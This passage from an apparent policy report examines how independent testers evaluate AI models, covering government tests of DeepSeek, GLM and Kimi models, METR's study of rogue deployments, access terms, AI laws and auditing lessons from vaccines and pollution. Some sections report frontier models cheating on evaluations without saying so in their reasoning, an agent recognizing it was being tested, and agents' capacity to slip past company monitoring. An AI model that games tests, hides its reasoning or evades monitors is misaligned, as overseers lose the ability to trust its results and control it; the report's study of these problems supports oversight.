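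Regulators responded by making their tests harder to predict. On 25 September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require extra testing to look for such software. A European working group was already adding road tests to the EU's approval process, and its members had supplied most of the data that ICCT (2014) combined from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a road test to win EU approval. A road test with published limits on speed, temperature and altitude is still partly predictable, so regulators also need some tests that manufacturers can't prepare for.

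### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Governments now run independent tests of AI models, which is easiest when anyone can download the weights. In April 2026, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, so DeepSeek could neither see the tasks nor interfere (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so it could be fairly confident that a low score on another test was not caused by a faulty installation.

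The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five subjects. Six of them show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
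| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Shown to few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating software) | Secret | 44% | 60% | 78% |

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the last three benchmarks in the table, which DeepSeek's report did not include. Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because the cybersecurity tasks were public and V4 Pro still did badly on them. It may be weaker at the kinds of work DeepSeek left out.

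CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine the results. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of success on a given task. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about a quarter of the time.

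A single ability score makes models easy to rank, but it depends on the mix of subjects, which CAISI weighted equally. UK AISI (2026) looked only at cybersecurity and put the leading open models four to seven months behind. A regulator can't determine from either figure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since a model can be eight months behind and still be dangerous.

CAISI also limited each cybersecurity task to one million tokens, weighted so that input counts for much less than output. Its budgets are therefore larger than they look and not directly comparable with UK AISI's. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budget. Equal budgets make the comparison between models fairer, but V4 Pro's scores are still lower bounds on what it can do.

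Reanalysis is impossible when the developer has published no relevant results, as with Z.ai, which released none on cybersecurity or safeguards for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks. A test made only of openly malicious requests would have greatly overstated how well its safeguards worked.

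### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so officials could read it before anyone could download the model. UK AISI and CAISI ran only two tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The first was ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it liked on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. (CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% two weeks earlier, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the change.)

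The second test was The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 attempted ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In one of the ten attempts, Kimi K3 took over the whole network.

Because of that one success, the institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. With five attempts instead of ten, they would have had an even chance of missing the success. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate well, since one success in ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

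The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. It had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it. The result therefore shows that the model can carry out a long attack, but not that it could break into a well-run company.

### How independent tests go wrong

Most faults that weaken a developer's test can also weaken an independent one. UK AISI admits that it is a long way from being able to claim that it draws out everything a well-motivated attacker could. CAISI did not test any models with their trained refusals removed, although users can remove them from an open model.

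Tasks can also become too easy. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in UK AISI's set of short cybersecurity exercises on every attempt. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so the institute could no longer measure the model's ability beyond that level. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports a similar problem, with Astra scoring 100% in two of three categories of single-skill challenges. Such a test can still refute a claim that a model lacks an ability, but it can't support a claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

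A model's score can be too high or too low. Cheating can inflate it, as METR found with GPT-5.4, and every model that UK AISI examined for cheating tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Software faults in the test can lower a score, as UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains. Someone therefore has to read what happened in each run. The model's written reasoning may not be enough, because the models often cheated without mentioning it there.

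The last problem is that the system being tested may recognize the test. Volkswagen exploited this by programming its cars to detect tests, but an AI agent may work it out for itself. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together some of the institute's recent research. A government tester that always uses the same software and the same kind of network could become easier to recognize than the developer. The tester can vary both and compare the model's behaviour across settings that reveal different amounts about the test.

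Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that no outside test limited to inputs and outputs can cover everything a model might do, because the model's behaviour depends on where people use it. They want testers to examine the model's internal workings as well. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its own tests, adding to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

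For these reasons, a test that finds no danger may be weak evidence of safety. In the hypothetical approval decision, lowering the test's sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.3 made the test worthless when the chance of danger was 5%.

A tester can get some idea of how much its test misses by running a model already known to have the ability. In earlier tests of The Last Ones, the two most successful models had completed the network in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI therefore knew that the network could be completed, which made Kimi K3's nine failures stronger evidence of limited ability than they would have been alone. But the two earlier models might have needed less help than Kimi K3, so the comparison can't rule out that better tools or prompts would have raised its score.

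## Access, legal powers and the tester's own independence

Unless a model's weights are public, an independent tester needs the developer's cooperation to access the model. The terms of that access can change the test results even if the developer does not intend to mislead anyone.

| What the tester needs | How the developer could shape the result | A term that limits this |
|---|---|---|
| The final model, and a version without refusals | Supplying an earlier or more restricted version | A hash of the weights, and notice of later changes |
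| The model's full written reasoning | Supplying a summary that omits signs of evaluation awareness | Unedited reasoning for every run |
| Enough computing capacity | Setting a low rate limit | A guaranteed number of tokens per day |
| Secrecy for its tasks | Logging the tasks and training later models on them | No logging of test content, or tests on the tester's own servers |
| The right to publish | Delaying the report or removing findings | Advance notice for the developer, but no veto |

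A rate limit, which caps how many tokens a user can process per minute, can badly weaken a test. The invented protocol for network attacks needs 300 attempts of 100 million tokens each, or 30 billion tokens. At a million tokens a minute, that takes about three weeks. A tester with one week would finish only about 100 attempts, so if none succeeded, it could rule out only success rates above 3%, rather than above 1%. Cutting the budget to about 34 million tokens per attempt would make room for all 300, but no model has completed UK AISI's simulated network The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

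A ban on logging is harder to arrange, because developers keep logs to catch misuse and a test of dangerous abilities looks much like misuse. One compromise is to let automated monitors scan the traffic without storing it. The tester can't easily verify that the developer stores nothing, so it is safer for the tester to run the model on its own servers if the developer allows it.

The developer also knows which account belongs to the tester. It could give that account more computing power, stricter filters or a different model. After release, the tester can repeat some of its runs from an ordinary customer account and compare the results.

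### METR's tests of four companies' internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what a nonprofit could obtain by negotiation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about the pace of progress, what the models could do, and how staff used and monitored them. METR says it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

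METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that would be very hard to stop.

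METR combined independent testing with reanalysis. It ran its own tests on the shared models and on public ones, and also used the companies' answers and published documents. A tester with access to a model can measure what it can do, but can't learn from the model alone whether a company's monitoring would catch the model. To assess monitoring, METR had to rely more on what the companies told it, although one of its staff had separately attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring systems.

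METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report as a whole, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had two strong protections. Until a company approved the disclosure of any of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling the public, so it could read its private report before deciding whether to stay. If five companies had joined and the one with the most alarming results had left, readers would have seen a report on the other four with no sign that anything was missing. There is no evidence that this happened, but an outsider couldn't tell if it had.

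Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and these removals are not marked in the text, so a reader reanalyzing METR's work would not know where the gaps were.

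METR is unusually open about how its dependence on strong working relationships with companies affected its judgement. It says this dependence influenced the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as how often to object to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is normal editorial practice. But a regulator has to decide about one company at a time, and a report that avoids comparisons gives the regulator little help in choosing which company to examine first.

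These pressures come from METR's need for developers to invite it back, not from payment. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though companies have given it access to models and free tokens. A regulator can avoid depending on invitations only if it has the legal power to demand access.

### What current laws and frameworks provide

| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | Reanalysis | New tests |
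|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not without risking a fine | Yes, using documents the Commission demands | Yes, by the Commission or experts it appoints |
| External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice | Yes, by not signing the Code | Not required | Yes, by evaluators the developer arranges |
| US cybersecurity framework | Yes | Unclear, because the process is classified | Yes, for cyber abilities only |
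| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | No, if it is large enough | Yes | Not required |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

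Article 92 lets the Commission test a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The first ground is a poor guide to when the Commission needs to run its own test, because a developer can fully document a test with weak elicitation. The second ground suits that case better, since the Commission doesn't have to find a gap in the documents first.

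The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This calls for new tests, but the developer still arranges them. Whether they are independent depends on who chooses the tasks and the elicitation.

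The United States has no comparable federal power to compel a test. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for assessing how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework was complete by its August deadline. Developers take part voluntarily, at the government's invitation.

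The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the order works. Agencies build a classified set of benchmarks, and a model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", the firms that get it before the public. Thirty days would be much longer than the week or less that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

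The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes. There are good reasons to keep cyberattack tests secret, since a published task soon stops being useful and might help attackers. But outsiders can't recheck the government's scoring or find out how much elicitation it used, so they have to trust its conclusion much as they would a developer's. The framework also includes no tests related to biological or chemical weapons.

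A separate agreement covers a wider range of risks but is also voluntary. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six developers. Under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards. Such a body could order new tests, but the companies it tested would also run it.

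### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring independent audits of large AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework that includes its capability thresholds and safeguards, and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. California and New York have similar disclosure rules but require no audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

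Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's obligations under the Act and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, which matches the wording that Charnock and colleagues quote from the law. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do, which is a form of reanalysis.

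A developer could pass such an audit while making a false safety claim. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to test each model on simulated networks with a budget of 10 million tokens. It runs the test, the model fails the task, and the auditor confirms that the developer kept its promise. The audit report would be accurate, but the model could still be dangerous if it would have succeeded with 100 million tokens. An auditor might notice the small budget and recommend a larger one, but the law doesn't require anyone to run the larger test.

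The law could indirectly lead to new tests. A developer has to explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. If it promises outside testing there, the auditor can check whether the testing happened, which gives the developer some reason to promise little.

The auditor must report any failure to comply substantially with the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, those amounts are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, far below the European maximum.

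### Political control of the American testing centre

A government tester doesn't depend on developers for income, but it does depend on the government. CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, remains part of the Commerce Department but is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a 29 September order to replace the older term.

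The centre has lost two directors this year. The first left in April, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

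It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its AI safety reports no longer appeared. The published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all date from before then. All three models are Chinese, so publishing unflattering results about them was a fairly easy test of the centre's independence. Publishing a finding that a leading American model was dangerous, just before its release, would be a much harder test.

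Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's ties to the White House had become closer, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials.

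Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and slightly less than the NRC spent on the first phase of its AP600 experiments in the 1990s. More money might let the centre run more sensitive tests, but the public would learn nothing from them if the centre couldn't publish the results.

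The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors to reduce the risk of error in the classified cyber tests. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so the centres don't rely on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. The assessors would give the NSA a technical second opinion, but they would do less to counter political pressure because they would still depend on the government.

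### Assurance levels

Testers who can't obtain full independence or access can at least state which of the four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues their work reached. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art soon aim for the second, at which auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

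A published level would help readers compare audits that reach the same conclusion with very different access. It would also make it harder for a developer to present a brief document review as a thorough inspection. But an auditor could reach a higher level by reading more company records without running the model, so the report should state separately which new tests the auditor ran.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An AI system can change enough within days or weeks to make a correct finding misleading. METR's assessment of rogue deployments covered a single month, and METR expected that in the following months agents would become much better at sustaining a rogue deployment. A regulator that used the report in December would be relying on tests of models the companies had since replaced.

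### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded assessments address access more directly. Charnock and colleagues define them as assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. On-site assessment is also safer for a developer than sending secret material to an outside office.

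METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The attacks exposed several previously unknown weaknesses, which a review of documents alone would probably have missed.

Deep access alone doesn't produce new evidence. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI were both reanalyses, because neither team ran tests on the unreleased models involved. Only the attack on Anthropic's monitors generated new test results.

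A regulator arranging an embedded assessment should therefore ask for the right to run experiments as well as access to the company's offices and systems. The evaluators could then use the company's infrastructure, which would avoid the problem of a missing scaffold or a low rate limit. However, the company could watch them work, and its staff might learn the hidden tasks.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would fix several weaknesses of METR's pilot. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive material under narrow rules, but could not redact findings just because it disliked them. The evaluators would state whether each redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to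 the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

Anthropic and OpenAI made their current arrangements with outside assessors voluntarily, so they may be able to change the terms. Anthropic dropped one planned check midway through METR's assessment, which shows why the contract should fix the scope before the work starts.

Working in the same building could also make evaluators more sympathetic to the people they assess. METR found that relationships affected its judgement during a project lasting a few weeks, and a permanent team would have much longer to form them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people move between auditing and industry in either direction. Rotating evaluators would also help, but each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

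### Who chooses and pays the tester

A tester with better access still has a reason to please the client. Several American proposals would have the government license private organisations to verify developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers, and Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than agencies do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

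The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out a flaw in this reasoning. Developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier competing for their business may gain more from being easy to satisfy than from being accurate. Licensing might exclude the worst verifiers, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of those that remained.

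One remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each job. Some evidence from other fields supports this approach, including an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which pollution auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who chose and paid them.

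The proposed fees are optional, which is a weakness. Developers that expect a bad result have the most reason to stay out, and they are the ones that most need auditing. The system could also suffer from the political pressure that worries CAISSI's critics. The Federation itself expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent, which is partly why it would leave the audits to private firms.

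The Institute for Law and AI prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial incentive to want an accurate test. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the policy. In the invented approval decision, a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 prevents an expected $80 million of harm when the chance of danger is 1% and the harm is $10 billion. If the policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer's expected saving is only $4 million. That would still cover a test on the scale of METR's eleven-week assessment, but the insurer would have little reason to pay for much more.

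The insurer also bears none of the public's loss when a safe model is delayed, so it may demand more caution than a regulator would. But if the law required insurance, the insurer could refuse to cover any developer that withheld its model or insisted on a silent exit. METR had no such leverage over the four companies it assessed.

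## Choosing which of many submissions to test

Even a regulator with the legal power to demand access can't test every model. It can reanalyze every submission, but it has to choose which to also test independently.

The regulator can estimate the value of testing any one submission as in the single approval decision. If it has too few testers, it should rank submissions by that value per week of testing. A six-week test worth $60 million yields $10 million a week, while a two-week test worth $30 million yields $15 million, so a team with six weeks available would do better to run three of the shorter tests.

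### Targeted and random selection

In targeted selection, the regulator tests the submissions that look most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if they are. In random selection, every submission has a known chance of being chosen, however good it looks.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 submissions a year and can test ten. After reanalyzing all 100, it puts 20 in a high-risk group and 80 in a low-risk group. Six of the high-risk submissions and four of the low-risk ones seriously understate what the model can do, and a test reveals this 80% of the time.

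| How the regulator uses its ten tests | Understated models it can expect to find |
|---|---|
| All ten in the high-risk group | 2.4 |
| Seven in the high-risk group, three at random in the low-risk group | 1.8 |
| All ten at random | 0.8 |

Targeting every test finds three times as many errors as choosing at random. But the regulator formed its groups by reanalyzing the developers' data, which may not reveal weak elicitation or other design bias. If twelve of the low-risk submissions were wrong instead of four, a regulator that never tested that group wouldn't find out. Three random tests a year would give it about a 32% chance of finding at least one of these errors in the first year, and about 85% within five years.

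Developers can also learn a targeting rule and exploit it. If the regulator concentrates on models close to a capability threshold, a developer that understates its model's score also makes the model less likely to be tested. Random selection removes that advantage, because a submission that looks safe can still be selected. EFSA uses both targeted and random selection when it picks studies for close checking.

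### How much random testing deters shading

A developer shades a result if it deliberately makes a model look safer than honest testing would, for instance by stopping elicitation early. Let *G* be what the developer gains by shading, *q* the chance of a random test, *d* the chance that a test catches the shading, and *F* the penalty. The expected penalty is *q* × *d* × *F*, so shading is unprofitable when

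*q* > *G*/(*dF*)

If shading gains the developer $50 million, the penalty is $1 billion, and a test would catch the shading half the time, then the required testing rate is 50/(0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. This assumes that the developer keeps the $50 million even if caught. If it also loses the gain, the required rate falls to 9.5%.

| Case | Random test rate needed |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% |
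| A test catches shading only a quarter of the time | 20% |
| The penalty is $100 million | 100% |
| The gain is $500 million | 100% |
| The penalty is $3 million | No rate is high enough |

The last case uses Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation of its AI safety law. Even if the regulator tested every submission, the expected penalty would be $1.5 million, far less than the $50 million gain. The European maximum of 3% of turnover reaches $1 billion only at a turnover of about $33 billion.

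False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an honest developer may also face a penalty. If a test wrongly flags 10% of honest submissions, shading raises the chance of a flag from 10% to 50%, or by 40 percentage points instead of 50. The required testing rate is then 12.5%, and each honest developer faces an expected penalty of $12.5 million. A regulator should therefore investigate a flag before imposing a large penalty.

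Having few submissions causes a different problem. A developer that submits one model a year and faces a 10% test rate would wait ten years, on average, for its first random test. Its managers may not take such a remote possibility seriously, and they have little experience for judging whether the regulator really tests 10% of submissions. The regulator could set a quota of one random test in every ten submissions, but after that test, developers would know that the rest of the ten would not be tested. Giving each submission an independent 10% chance of selection avoids this, but leaves a 35% chance that none of the ten is tested.

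The calculation also assumes that the developer knows it is shading its results. A developer that believes its elicitation was good isn't shading deliberately, so the threat of a penalty can't make it stop. A penalty for carelessness might persuade it to spend more on elicitation, but could also discourage it from looking for its own mistakes. Random tests can still find unintended errors, and the regulator can count that as a benefit even if the tests deter nobody.

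### Vaccine lot release

Vaccine regulators review the manufacturer's data for every lot and add laboratory tests where they see a need. A lot is a quantity of vaccine from one production process and should be uniform. The *Guideline for Lot Release of Human Vaccines* (2021) from SAHPRA, South Africa's medicines regulator, explains that an independent body examines each lot before it goes on the market because healthy people receive vaccines and the effects of a substandard lot may not become known for years.

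The guideline follows advice from the World Health Organization (WHO) that the authority should at least review the manufacturer's summary protocol, a signed document that summarizes the production steps and test results for the lot. The authority may also test the vaccine itself. Reviewing a protocol is a limited form of reanalysis because the reviewer sees a summary, not the laboratory's raw data. But the authority generally approves the protocol's format and content when it licenses the vaccine, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to leave out a test with unfavorable results later. An AI regulator could similarly decide which results every developer must report.

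National practice on testing varies. South Africa's laboratory considers the product's safety and quality record since it went on sale, and may do less testing if a recognized foreign laboratory has already released the lot. Australia's regulator, the TGA, can accept an overseas certificate or have its own laboratory assess the batch, and may run tests in either case. In the UK, every batch gets independent laboratory testing, but the amount depends on risk. NIBSC's *Batch release*, from the British control laboratory, lists the main considerations:

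- the type and complexity of the product
- its manufacturing and testing history
- the laboratory's experience with the product and its manufacturer
- changes or emerging issues that could affect quality

The South African tests are closer to re-runs than to independent tests. The laboratory uses the manufacturer's methods, equipment, reagents and reference standards as far as it can, so that it can compare its results with the manufacturer's. This is a good way to find a faulty lot or a misreported result. But if the manufacturer's method fails to detect a defect, the laboratory's version will probably miss it too.

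If a lot fails, the laboratory investigates the cause with the manufacturer before deciding whether to reject the lot. If the investigation confirms a defect, the manufacturer has to destroy the lot. The investigation protects manufacturers against laboratory error, but it also gives them a chance to argue away an unwelcome result.

### Later sampling of approved vaccines

WHO separately assesses vaccines that United Nations agencies may buy, a process called prequalification. Two laboratories first test three to five lots in parallel (Rosskopf, 2020, *Vaccines' testing by WHO and the WHO-National Control Laboratory Network for Biologicals*). WHO keeps testing the vaccine after listing it. Under its 2013 procedure, it selects three to five lots at least once a year from those the manufacturer has supplied to United Nations agencies (WHO, 2013). By 2020, according to Rosskopf, it usually chose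 two or three based on risk and preferred lots close to expiry. Vaccines tend to weaken with age, so these lots are more likely to reveal a problem.

WHO chooses from lots already supplied, so a manufacturer can't make a special batch for the test. But WHO asks the manufacturer for the samples, so it still depends on the company to send vials that represent the lot.

A sample this small can't show that nearly all lots are good. If 5% of a manufacturer's lots were defective, a random sample of three would have only a 14% chance of including a defective one. The annual tests therefore supplement the national authority's review of every lot and would be a poor replacement for it. A failure can still have consequences for the manufacturer. WHO may recommend closer monitoring or advise United Nations agencies to stop buying the vaccine, and some failures lead to a complete reassessment.

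If two of its contracted laboratories get conflicting results for a vaccine, WHO may ask a third to test it and may convene experts to assess all the results. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule before testing begins, so that neither side can choose its preferred laboratory after seeing the scores.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, WHO's *Operational Tool for efficient and effective lot release* (2021) advised countries not to retest vaccines from assured sources that a competent authority had already tested and released. Retesting could delay vaccination and use up the vaccine's shelf life and scarce reference materials. Manufacturers would also have had to teach their methods to many laboratories at once. WHO recommended relying on the first authority's certificate, although an error by that authority could then affect every country that relied on it.

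None of these regulators' documents reports how often laboratory tests disagree with protocol review, so it is hard to say how much the tests add. Rosskopf says that WHO gives its test results to donors and anonymizes the national release data it includes. Publishing the rate of disagreement would help regulators decide how much testing to do. If laboratories almost never contradicted a protocol, they could probably test fewer lots, unless manufacturers were honest only because their lots might be tested.

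### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on checking a random sample of results. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, but they hired and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000. Auditors had apparently not taken some of the readings they reported.

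The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and included 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-measurements earned more.

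The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants too, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings. The results for particulates, an air pollutant, were very different:

| Plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
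| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

The auditors had mostly reported readings just inside the limit, where the readings would look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. A regulator could have noticed the cluster just below the limit by reanalyzing the reports, but would have needed new measurements to rule out that plants really did aim for that level.

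Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives changed their behaviour, and that the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from plants far above it.

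The regulator's penalties help explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and other plants a much weaker one, as the deterrence calculation would predict.

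### What re-measurement contributed

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from re-measurement, because every plant in the new system also had its auditor assigned and paid centrally. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that re-measurement had an effect of its own. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured one of their other clients, perhaps because they realized someone might check this work too. But the researchers did not randomize this comparison, and recent checks made no such difference at plants in the new system.

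Reported pollution also rose sharply in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which is nonexperimental evidence that the bonus helped. Re-measurement was partly responsible, because the regulator couldn't have paid for accuracy without measuring it. But Duflo and colleagues argue that re-measurement alone would have given auditors only a weak incentive to be accurate, because a reputation for leniency would still have been valuable if plants could choose their auditors.

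The re-measurement visits also had the advantage of being unannounced. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced emissions during official tests.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

A second experiment by the same team gives a reason not to rely on random selection alone. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the regulatory inspection rate at some plants in India and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

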